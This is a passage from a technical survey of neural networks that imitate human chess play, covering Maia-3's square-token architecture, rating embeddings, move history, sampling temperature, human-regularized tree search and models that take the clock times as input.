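Halving the training time made little difference. The researchers concluded that the number of games was the main limit, and that a bigger network would help little without more games. This held for their design, but within a year or so a much smaller network with a different design had outperformed Allie.

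### Maia-3: a token for every square

Monroe and colleagues argued that both earlier ways of dividing the input suit chess badly, because a model that reads moves has to keep reconstructing the board, and each of Maia-2's feature maps covers all 64 squares. Their architecture, Chessformer, makes each square a token. Maia-3 is a Chessformer they trained on human games.

Maia-3 receives 352 numbers for each square of the board. Twelve show which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stands there in the current position, and another 84 show the same for the seven positions before it. The remaining 256 are two embeddings of 128 numbers, one for each player's rating. The board always appears from the perspective of the player to move.

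The new component is Geometric Attention Bias. Ordinary attention has no notion of where tokens lie, so designers have to add one. In text, the distance between two words usually serves well enough. On a chessboard, the opposite corners a1 and h8 are as far apart as squares can be, yet a bishop can cross between them in one move, and the connection matters only if there is such a bishop and the diagonal is open. Maia-3 therefore computes the connections afresh for each position. The score that decides how much square *i* draws on square *j* is

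$$a_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}$$

where **q**<sub>i</sub> is the query of square *i*, **k**<sub>j</sub> is the key of square *j*, *d* is the length of those lists and *B*<sub>ij</sub> is the geometric bias.

To compute *B*, the network reduces each square's token to 32 numbers, joins the 64 results and reduces them to 128 numbers that summarize the whole position. It uses this summary to compute a weight for each of 128 learned templates, which are 64-by-64 tables of connections between squares. *B* is the weighted sum of these templates. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and the network computes a separate *B* for each head. In the paper's example of a white rook on c1, the query and key terms are high for important pieces, *B* is high for squares a rook's move away, and their sum singles out a pinned black knight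 on c5.

In versions with about 5 million parameters, move-matching accuracy was 55.4% with the geometric bias, compared with 54.7% with a fixed embedding for each square and 54.6% with a bias that depended only on the displacement between squares. A version with 3 million parameters and the geometric bias did about as well as the larger ones without it.

The part of the network that outputs moves has the same geometry. For each square, the network computes one list of numbers for moves that start there and another for moves that end there. The score for moving from *s* to *t* is the dot product of the start list for *s* and the destination list for *t*, scaled as in attention. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, with extra terms for the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. Castling counts as a king move of two squares. Monroe and colleagues say this source-destination head makes the network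 easier to study, but they do not claim that it improves accuracy.

### How the network receives a rating

Maia-2 gives everyone rated from 1500 to 1599 the same embedding, and everyone from 2000 upwards another, so it cannot tell a strong club player from a grandmaster. Allie and Maia-3 learn only two embeddings, one for very weak and one for very strong play, and blend them. For a rating *k*, Maia-3 uses

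$$\mathbf{e}_k = \gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000 - k}{5000}$$

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000 = 0.7, so the player's embedding is 0.7 times the weak embedding plus 0.3 times the strong one. At 1600 the weights are 0.68 and 0.32. Allie's scale runs from 500 to 3000, which gives a 1500 player weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

With blending, the network doesn't have to learn each rating separately from what may be very few games, and nearby ratings get nearly the same input. Tang and colleagues had chosen separate bands because play does not change linearly as ratings rise. But the moves can still change nonlinearly when the embedding changes linearly, since the later layers can respond to it in complicated ways. A setting of 1500 doesn't guarantee that the program will score like a 1500 player.

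### What Maia-3 scored

Monroe and colleagues trained three sizes of the model on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels had roughly equal weight. They then tested the models on the same 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used to test Allie.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters | Earlier moves | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes | No |
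| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | Yes | No |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | Yes | No |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes | Yes |
| Allie, policy only | 55.7% | 355 million | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No | No |
| Maia, closest network | 51.6% | 92 million in all | Yes | No |

The margin of error is about 0.1 points. The original table marks Maia as having no information about earlier moves, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues say they gave it the previous 12 plies, so the table here marks it as having that information.

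The smallest Maia-3 came within half a point of Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters. The medium Maia-3 is the same size as Maia-2 and scored 4.6 points higher. In the 5-million-parameter model, earlier positions accounted for 1.4 points and the geometric bias for 0.7. If those effects are similar in the medium model, the square tokens, the training data and other differences account for the remaining 2.5 points or so. Training on blitz games probably explains little of this, since the blitz version of Maia-2 that Siu and Istead tested scored only 52.3% on their version of the same test set.

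Maia-3's lead over the other models grows with the players' ratings. For very strong play, it is about five percentage points more accurate than other models that do not search. At low and intermediate levels, its accuracy levels off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better network soon has nothing more to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes more chess understanding. Enlarging the model helped several times as much with strong play as with weak play, which fits this explanation. Further gains in accuracy will therefore probably improve training partners for masters more than those for beginners.

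*Matilda* (2026), which builds a search program on top of Maia-3, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. The paper made that claim a few months before Dziwniel and Lu published their network, which also receives the clock times.

### What the earlier moves add

The best move in a chess position does not depend on how the position arose, apart from details such as castling rights and repetition. Tang and colleagues relied on this when they gave Maia-2 only the current board. They accepted that earlier moves might influence people's choices but judged the effect to be small. Leaving out those moves reduced the computation needed for training and let the model work on puzzles and other positions that have no move history.

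Networks predict human moves more accurately when they are given the preceding moves as well as the current position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the previous 12 plies added about three percentage points to Maia's accuracy. In the later 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions brought no further gain. The benefit was greatest at low ratings and shrank steadily as ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues think this is because previous moves reveal something about the player, which helps most at the ratings where players vary most.

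Kumar S (2026) gives a much larger estimate in *Otter*, after training a network with 15.3 million parameters on 117 million rapid games. A version given only the board and the players' ratings matched 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding clock information raised it to 55.2%. Kumar S concludes that the lack of move history is the main limitation of models such as Maia-2.

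The five-point gain from history may be overstated. Otter's version without history scored more than five points below Maia-2's published result, although both had the same kind of information. The test sets differ, and Otter's includes the opening, but the gap suggests that this version was a weak baseline, which any extra input would have helped more than it would a strong one. History and clock together added 12.6 points in the first ten plies, where most of the earlier moves can usually be inferred from the position. A strong network should have been able to achieve much of that gain from the board alone.

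The Maia-3 comparison is more convincing because the version without history was already good. In that comparison, history adds between one and two points for a modern network. Most of that gain needs only a few moves of history. When Kumar S cut the history to the last five moves, Otter still scored 54.0%.

A model that depends on earlier moves could do badly when it has none. Monroe and colleagues therefore hid a random amount of the history in 5% of the training examples, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.05 points. A teacher can still give the model a puzzle, which has no move history, so Tang and colleagues' practical reason for leaving history out largely no longer applies.

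### The same architecture in an engine

To test whether imitating club players requires a different network design from beating grandmasters, Monroe and colleagues used Chessformer for both. They trained the engine version to match the choices of Leela's search in self-play games. It had the same square tokens, geometric bias and source-destination head as Maia-3.

Leela with a 191-million-parameter Chessformer then played Leela with an older convolutional network of almost the same size. In three matches of 2,000 games each, with progressively more thinking time, the Chessformer version was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points (±7). It won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931 in the first match. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won three computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, beating it in the final of one. For someone who wants an engine for analysis,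 this gain in strength is the more valuable result.

Using the geometric bias instead of a fixed embedding for each square made small networks that played without search 83 Elo points stronger. The same change raised the accuracy of small human-move models by 0.7 points.

Maia-3 and BT4, the Leela network that Siu and Istead tested, are both Chessformers, but on the blitz positions from Allie's test, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves and BT4 only 41.3%. The two figures come from separate studies with slightly different versions of the test, since Allie's policy scored 56.4% in one and 55.7% in the other, but that difference is too small to explain a 16-point gap. Maia-2 and Maia-3, which share a goal but differ in architecture, are about five points apart. In these comparisons, the network's training goal and the players whose games it learns from matter far more than its architecture.

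So a design that works well for strength can also work well for human-likeness, but the two goals still conflict. If most 1500-rated players would miss the best move in a position, a program can't both play that move and play like them. The conflict shrinks as players get better and agree with engines more often.

### Steering an engine with words

Siu and Istead built their system, UniMaia, on BT4 and left the engine's weights unchanged. They added a new layer alongside each of BT4's layers. A language model processes a written description of the game, with details such as the players' ratings and the opening, and feeds the result to the new layers, each of which sends a correction into the engine's calculation. The corrections start at zero, so before training UniMaia plays exactly like BT4. Training on human games gradually teaches it to play differently.

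Given a description of the players, UniMaia matched 55.5% of moves on Allie's blitz positions, 14 points more than BT4 alone and about one point less than Allie's policy in the same test. It was trained on about 67 million moves, compared with 9 billion positions for Maia-2. The engine's network evidently computes much of what is needed to predict human moves, even though it learned from games no person played. However, the new layers contain many weights, so the result does not mean that a simple adjustment turns an engine into a human-move model. In later experiments, retraining the whole network seemed to work even better.

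The written descriptions give a user control that a rating alone cannot. When the description named an opening, UniMaia matched 71% of human moves in opening positions, compared with 62% for Allie, which had no such information. This control could suit a player who wants to practise against a particular opening.

Small changes in wording can noticeably change UniMaia's moves. At ratings far below those in its training data, it drifts back towards stronger play, probably because the underlying engine is unchanged. The language model also requires a lot of computation, and full training took a month on two high-end graphics processors. Siu and Istead did not compare UniMaia with Maia-3 or test it in games against people.

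## Making the model play at a chosen strength

A network that predicts the moves of 1500-rated players will not necessarily score like a 1500-rated player. It supplies only a probability for each legal move. The developer must decide how the program picks a move from these probabilities and whether it looks ahead first, and these choices can make the same network play at very different strengths. Someone who wants a fair game needs the program's results to match the rating they have chosen, which is called strength calibration. Calibration matters much less to a teacher, who can read a pupil's likely mistakes directly from the probabilities.

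### Why the most likely move is often too good

Suppose a game contains five critical positions, and in each one 60% of players at some level find the right move. If the positions are independent, a player finds all five with probability 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 7.8%, and finds three on average. A model that has learned these percentages perfectly and always plays the most likely move finds all five every time. Its move-matching accuracy in these positions is 60%, the highest possible, but it plays far better than the players it is meant to imitate.

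The right move can be the most likely one without being played by a majority. If 30% of beginners find it and the other 70% divide evenly among ten mistakes, each mistake has a probability of only 7%, so the model always plays the right move even though most beginners don't. The effect should be largest for weak players if their mistakes are the most scattered.

Always playing the most likely move removes the errors that individual players make on their own, but not the ones most players make. If 60% of players fall into a trap, the model falls into it every time, and an opponent who has found the trap can keep winning with it.

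In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues told Lichess users that each Maia network plays above the level of the games it learned from. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out one another's mistakes. Maia still blunders, because many players at the same level make the same blunders. When a person made a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time.

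Three of the Maia networks play on Lichess as bots. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) concludes from their Lichess ratings that the weakest network outplays the people it imitates. But the ratings also suggest that strength rises much more slowly from one network to the next than it does among the people they imitate. The strongest network learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it performs clearly below 1950 in everything except bullet, where people have little time to calculate either. Moving up from Maia 1100 to Maia 1900 therefore raises the difficulty by less than the 800 points in the names.

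### Sampling and temperature

The obvious remedy is sampling, where the program picks each move at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. A program that samples finds all the right moves in the five critical positions 7.8% of the time, the same rate as one person.

Developers can also adjust how random the draw is, with a number called the temperature. If the network gives move *m* the probability *p*(*m*), then at temperature *T* the program plays it with probability

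$$p_T(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/T}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the program uses the network's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likely moves, and as *T* approaches zero the program always plays the most likely one. Higher temperatures make unlikely moves more common. The table applies the formula to the invented position from earlier, in which 60%, 30% and 10% of people choose moves that lose 0, 20 and 60 centipawns.

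| Temperature | Most popular move | Second choice | Third choice | Average centipawn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 5 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 12 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 18 |

People lose 12 centipawns on average in this position, which a temperature of 1 matches. Temperature doesn't change which move is most likely, so all four settings have the same move-matching accuracy.

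Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, explained how a low temperature can make a model stronger than the players it learned from, and measured the effect. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue the text of Lichess games character by character, without showing them the board or the players' ratings. They called the models ChessFormer, but these are unrelated to the Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3. The three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish.

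At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of roughly 1500. This put the 1000 model more than 400 points above the best players in its training data. The 1500 model did not surpass its training data at any temperature.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that lowering the temperature is necessary for this, at least in a simplified setting. Suppose *k* players contribute equally to the data, and *R*(*f*<sub>i</sub>) is the average quality of the moves of player *i*. A perfectly trained model learns the average of their move probabilities, written *f̄*. If it samples at *T* = 1, its quality is the average of theirs:

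$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that averages its players' move choices cannot play better than the best of them. At a low temperature, the model favours the most popular moves, and it can outplay the best player if those moves are better on average than any one player's. The proof assumes unlimited data and players who are all equally likely to have faced each position. The second assumption does not hold in real games, because players of different strength reach different positions.

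To see where the extra strength came from, the researchers used Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the 1000 model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in relatively few positions, as one would expect if the model improved mainly by no longer making occasional blunders.

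The failure of the 1500 model fits the same explanation. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the training data became less varied as the rating limit rose. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. A vote among weaker players will not produce everything a stronger player knows. This also fits the Lichess ratings of the Maia bots, which outperform the players they imitate at the bottom of the scale but not at the top.

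The exact ratings are less certain than the direction of the effect. The models played Stockfish rather than people, and the researchers had rated those Stockfish levels by playing them against the Maia bots. A model also lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Such failures are probably more common at high temperatures, so some of the measured gain may come from writing legal moves more reliably.

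The user can sometimes choose the temperature. CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the software that runs the released networks, has separate settings for the two players' ratings, the temperature and a threshold called top-p. With top-p, the program keeps the most likely moves until their probabilities add up to the threshold, then samples from those, so a setting of 1 keeps every move.

Top-p helps prevent absurd moves. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.95 removes model B's queen blunder and cuts its average loss from 56 centipawns to about 12, close to people's. But real players also make rare blunders, and the same threshold removes those. If the threshold is too low, the program becomes too strong again.

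Sampling also treats each move as if a different player were making it. Suppose half the players at some level find the right move in a critical position 90% of the time and the other half find it 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. In games with five such positions, the better half get all five right 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall figure is about 30%. A program that samples from the average gets all five right only 7.8% of the time. It makes as many mistakes as the players do overall but spreads them more evenly across games. A model that receives the earlier moves, as Maia-3 does, can partly avoid this, because a player's previous moves are evidence of which half the player belongs to.

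### Nearly equal predictors at different strengths

*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, October 2026) compared three recent human-move models, Maia-3, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1, on prediction and strength. Marcus, a developer, built Chessbook-1 for the training games on Chessbook, a commercial chess service. The original Allie project's page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, recommends its successor, Allie 2.0, for better performance, greater speed and support for every Lichess time control.

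All the test positions came from September 2026, after each model's training data ended. One set contained 28,000 blitz positions, 4,000 from each of seven rating bands from 600 to above 2600, and left out time scrambles. Another contained 30,000 positions from rated games of every kind, about a third of them bullet. Each model received the position, the players' ratings and any other input it could use. Stockfish 18 evaluated every legal move, so Marcus could compare a model's whole policy, not just its first choice, with what people played.

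| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
| Training data ends | July 2026 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
| Receives the clock times | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on the blitz set | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Typical probability of the human move (geometric mean) | 27.3% | 27.6% | 27.9% |
| Marcus's score for matching strength, out of 100 | 81 | 56 | 48 |

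The three models are effectively tied at predicting blitz moves, since the margin of error for the differences is about 0.3 points. Allie 2.0 has about 70 times as many parameters as Maia-3 but predicts these moves almost no better. On the mixed set, Allie 2.0 led the other two models by about a point in most rating bands. That set contains many situations absent from Maia-3's training data, such as bullet games and time scrambles.

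The models differ much more in how well they match a chosen strength. Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, according to Marcus, and Allie 2.0 strays from the right strength at both low and high ratings. Allie 2.0 is the best predictor of the three but has the lowest score for matching strength.

These strength scores need an independent check because Marcus designed the 100-point scale and also built the model that came first on it. Marcus's stated aim for the model was to match a random Lichess opponent at any rating. The prediction results are easier to trust because Chessbook-1 had no advantage on the blitz set and was more than a point behind the other two for players rated below 1000. Models with equal accuracy could also plausibly differ in strength, as models A and B in the earlier example would.

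Marcus also tested a version of Stockfish limited to each player's rating. It matched only 24% to 40% of human moves, no better than the depth-limited versions in the 2020 test, while Maia-2 matched about 50%. So despite their errors in strength, all three new models play far more like people than a weakened engine does.

A developer could correct a consistent error in strength by relabelling the settings. If a model scores like a 1350 player when the user asks for 1200, the menu can list that setting as 1350. The opponent would then score as labelled, but it would still play the moves typical of 1200-rated players, with fewer of their errors. Relabelling also cannot produce an opponent weaker than the model's lowest setting or stronger than its highest.

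### Search for players who calculate

Strong players are harder to model, because no temperature makes the model strong enough. Go programs that only imitate people have had the same difficulty. Jacob and colleagues note that these programs had not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers, even after training on the games of top experts and masters.

A likely reason is that strong players calculate moves ahead. In one middlegame position, Allie gave Black a 67% chance of winning, but White found a queen sacrifice that won the game. Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, say it has blind spots for checkmates and sacrifices because a network can hardly judge them reliably without looking ahead.

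Yet the tree search that McIlroy-Young and colleagues added to Maia had made it worse at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues traced this loss to the settings, which came from a standard engine. At each step, Monte Carlo tree search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here *s* is the position, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the search's current forecast of the result after move *a*, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried that move. τ(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network gives the move before any search, and the constant *c* sets the weight of that probability. If *c* is very large, the search divides its simulations among the moves roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, and the program plays much as it would without search. If *c* is close to zero, the search favors the moves with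 the best forecasts, regardless of how likely people are to play them.

An engine's developers choose *c* for strength alone. When τ comes from human games, staying close to τ is also a goal in itself, so *c* should be larger.

One can write this compromise as a single formula. Let π(*a*) be the probability with which the program will play move *a*. The program should get good results but stay close to the human policy, so it maximises

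$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. λ sets the price of departing from human play. The probabilities must add up to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*a*) to zero gives

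$$Q(a) - \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

Solving for π(*a*), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The program thus starts with the human probability of each move and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's forecast result.

In a position with two sensible moves, the natural move might have a human probability of 0.70 and a forecast of 0.50, and the better move a human probability of 0.30 and a forecast of 0.60. With λ = 1, the better move's factor is only *e*<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.11, times the natural move's, so the program plays the natural move about 68% of the time and the better one 32%. With λ = 0.1, the ratio rises to *e*, or about 2.72, and the program plays the natural move about 46% of the time and the better one 54%. The better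 move becomes the program's most likely choice once λ falls below about 0.12.

Lowering the temperature in this position has the opposite effect. At *T* = 0.5 the natural move rises from 70% to 84%, because temperature changes a move's probability based only on how popular the move is. Search adds information about how good each move is, so it can help where a vote among players cannot.

Jacob and colleagues used the exponential formula in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. With one setting, it predicted human moves about as well as plain imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. For chess and Go they used ordinary tree search, which approximates a slightly different compromise, with π and τ exchanged in the penalty. The solution is then π(*a*) = λτ(*a*)/(α − *Q*(*a*)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-move example, this gives 68% and 32% for λ = 1, and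 45% and 55% for λ = 0.1. These percentages are very close to those from the exponential formula, and the researchers likewise found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little.

### What this search did in chess and Go

The chess experiment used three of the original Maia networks without further training. For Go, the researchers trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. Each search ran 50 simulations. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each program matched, with a standard error of about 0.1 points or less.

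| Network and players | No search | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

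With a suitable *c*, search improved the prediction of human moves in every row. The largest gain was 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 points at 1500 and 1.1 points at 1900. The best value of *c* was also lower for the strongest players, so the search could depart further from the network's initial prediction. Both patterns are to be expected if stronger players look further ahead and respond to smaller differences between moves.

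The right-hand column shows how the earlier experiment could have gone wrong. When *c* is 0.5, search lowers Maia 1100's accuracy by nearly four points, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also found a loss. Search makes a program less human-like when it can override the human policy too easily.

Search improved each Maia network's predictions even more when the network predicted players rated above its training level. So people's moves change as they improve in partly the same way that a program's moves change when it looks ahead. Researchers did not find this similarity when they weakened Stockfish by reducing its search depth, so search models human improvement better when it starts from a network trained on human games.

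The same search made the programs much stronger. At each value of *c*, the network with search played 1,000 games against the same network without it, both sampling at temperature 1. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of the games while still predicting people's moves better than the plain network did. A 90% score corresponds to a difference of about 380 Elo points.

A gain of that size could close the gap between Maia 1900 and the players it imitates, which Jacob and colleagues put at hundreds of points. But a program's wins against a copy of itself do not establish its rating among people, and the researchers did not test their program against human opponents. For Maia 1100, the extra strength would widen the gap, because it already outplays the players it imitates when it chooses its most likely move.

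### Searching longer where people think longer

A search of fixed length treats an obvious recapture and a crisis in the same way, while people move at once in some positions and think for a long time in others. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the length of Allie's search depend on how long a person would probably think, which the network predicts along with the move. For a predicted time of *t* seconds, the number of simulations is

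$$N = \lfloor b\,t \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The researchers chose the constant *b* so that the average position gets 50 simulations. If the average prediction were five seconds, *b* would be 10, and Allie would run 10 simulations when it expected a person to move after one second and 200 when it expected 20 seconds of thought. The number depends on the prediction and not on the real clock, so Allie searches equally far on a slow computer and a fast one.

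In ordinary tree search, λ is proportional to *c*/√*N*, so the pull towards the human policy weakens as the number of simulations, *N*, grows. Without a correction, Allie would depart furthest from human play in the positions where people think hardest. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by making *c* proportional to √*N*, which keeps λ constant. For example, a search with 200 simulations uses a value of *c* twice as large as one with 50.

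On the blitz positions from Allie's test set, this adaptive search and a standard search that always ran 50 simulations both matched human moves only 0.2 percentage points more often than Allie without search. The small advantage of adaptive search appeared only among players rated 2300 and above. Few people play at that level. A rating of 2500 is higher than those of 99.6% of Lichess players.

Jacob and colleagues had found a gain from search of more than a point at 1900, far below 2300. The difference may arise because Allie's much larger network already predicts most of what a short search would find at that level. Time controls may also contribute. Allie's test contains only blitz games, whereas the Maia networks also learned from slower ones, and Jacob and colleagues found evidence that search improves prediction more when players have more time.

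In games against people, adaptive search matched its opponents' strength more closely than standard search did, especially against the strongest players. This is the reason to prefer adaptive search, since offline accuracy does not favor it.

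## Adding the clock: haste, thinking time and resignation

Allie predicts how long a person would think, but its input includes only the time control, such as 3+2, and not the time left on either clock. Its input is therefore the same whether a player has two minutes left or four seconds. The Maia models have no clock input either, and their training games leave out time trouble. These omissions matter most when the program is used as a blitz opponent.

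### What haste does to people's moves

People play worse when they run short of time, but the effect is hard to isolate. Anderson and colleagues studied positions with at most six pieces from three-minute online games and plotted the blunder rate against the seconds left. The rate rose sharply as the clock approached zero but was nearly flat above about ten seconds. The danger in the position again mattered more than the time left. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in positions where 40% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions where 80% were.

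In the same games, the moves that took longer were more often blunders. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found a similar pattern among professionals. They analysed more than 215,000 moves from in-person games, comparing each player's moves within the same game. In blitz, a move that took ten seconds longer was about nine percentage points less likely to be the engine's first choice, even after they allowed for the complexity of the position and the time remaining. This is presumably because people think longest about the problems they find hardest and still get many of them wrong, not because thinking makes moves worse.

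Comparisons of hurried and unhurried play have the same weakness. Players usually run short of time late in the game, when the positions are different, so their moves may change because of the positions as well as the time pressure.

### One policy for every clock

A model without a clock input has only one set of probabilities for each position. If *k* stands for the state of the clocks, the policy it learns for move *m* in position *s* is

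$$p(m \mid s) = \sum_k p(k \mid s)\,p(m \mid s, k)$$

A model that doesn't see the clocks learns an average of how people play a position at different clock times, weighted by how often those times occur with that position in the training games. For example, if players blunder 5% of the time in a certain kind of position when they have plenty of time and 15% when they are in time trouble, and a fifth of the training examples come from time trouble, the model will blunder 7% of the time whatever the clock. That makes it slightly too weak when people have time and much too strong when they don't.

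Discarding moves made in time trouble, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues did for Maia, and Monroe and colleagues did for Maia-3, causes a different error. In the example, a model trained that way would blunder 5% of the time even in a scramble, like a player with time to think.

A network can sometimes infer the state of the clock from the moves. In one endgame, White was a queen ahead and Stockfish gave White a 98% chance of winning, but Allie gave Black a 75% chance. Zhang and colleagues think Allie inferred from White's earlier moves, which included blundering a rook, that White was short of time.

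### The same network with and without a clock

In November 2026, Dziwniel and Lu published a direct test. They started from Chessformer, the architecture of Maia-3, and added four tokens to the 64 that represent the squares. One describes the time control, two give the players' remaining time, and the fourth summarises how long the players took over the last eight plies. Attention lets the calculation for every square use these tokens. Each clock token blends two learned embeddings, as Maia-3 does for ratings, but on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between 5 and 10 seconds counts about as much as the difference between 50 and 100.

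Two versions, each with about 23 million parameters, were trained for a million steps on the same 1.8 billion Lichess positions. The set gave equal weight to bullet, blitz and rapid games and included time scrambles. One version received the real clock data and the other received zeros. The table shows how often each matched the human move in 1,485,359 positions from May 2026.

| Share of starting time left | Clock-aware | Clock-blind | Gap in points |
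|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Under 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

In a three-minute game, the 5% mark is nine seconds. Only about 3% of the test positions fall below it, so they contribute about a tenth of the overall gain. Three pairs of shorter training runs gave similar gains, averaging 0.61 points overall and 2.36 points below the 5% mark, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. Below that mark, the gain rose from 1.9 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 to 2.7 points for those rated 2100 to 2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players are more practised in time scrambles and therefore more predictable.

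Dziwniel and Lu also sampled moves from the two policies in about 329,000 positions and compared their centipawn loss with that of the moves people played. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had over half their time left, and 136 when they had under 5%. The clock-aware model's average loss stayed within a few centipawns of people's throughout. In the last 5%, it lost 1.4 more than they did, which is within the margin of error. The clock-blind model was too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong in the last 5%, where it lost 14.9 centipawns less than they did, as expected of an averaged policy.

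The model without clock data thus lost about 121 centipawns per move in the last 5%. Most of the rise from 60 to 136 must therefore be associated with things a network can detect on the board or in the recent moves. Haste adds to the losses, but the kinds of position that arise late in a game probably add more.

### Changing only the clock

Dziwniel and Lu then changed only the clock inputs for 183,426 positions in which the player had actually been short of time. The table gives the blunder rates for positions where the player had under 5% of their time left.

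| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model, real clock data | 11.4% |
| Clock-blind model | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware model, data indicating ample time | 9.0% |

This experiment shows more than the accuracy gap does. The gap shows that clock data help a network predict moves, but the data might help only by indicating the type of game, without making the model play worse under pressure. Some of the gap could also come from training, because the clock-aware and clock-blind models are separate networks. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the clock-aware model false clock data, they kept the board, the players' ratings and the network's weights the same, so only the clock inputs can have caused the drop from 11.4% to 9.0%.

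On another sample, the model's blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the starting time left.

The experiment identifies a cause of the model's blunders, but not necessarily of people's, because it didn't test whether human players' blunder rate would also fall to 9.0% if they had more time. Late endgames with nearly full clocks must also be rare in the training games, so the model may be less reliable in those positions. The blunder rates come from a single training run of each model.

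A teacher could still use the same method on a pupil's mistake. If the model gives the bad move a high probability with four seconds left but a low one with two minutes left, the pupil probably needs to manage time better. If the probability hardly changes, the pupil may not understand the position. Dziwniel and Lu did not test this use, and averages over thousands of positions may not be much help in explaining one mistake.

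Dziwniel and Lu also trained a clock-aware model with 79 million parameters, the same size as Maia-3. It predicted moves 1.3 points more accurately than Maia-3 over the whole test set and 4.9 points more accurately in the last 5% of players' time. This comparison is less controlled, because the two models had different training data and Maia-3's included no time scrambles. But when they replaced the clock times and recent move times with those from a random position at the same time control, 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared. That probably overstates how much the clock helps, since false data can mislead a network that relies on them. In the matched pair of smaller models, clock data added only 2.45 points.

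### Other models with a clock input

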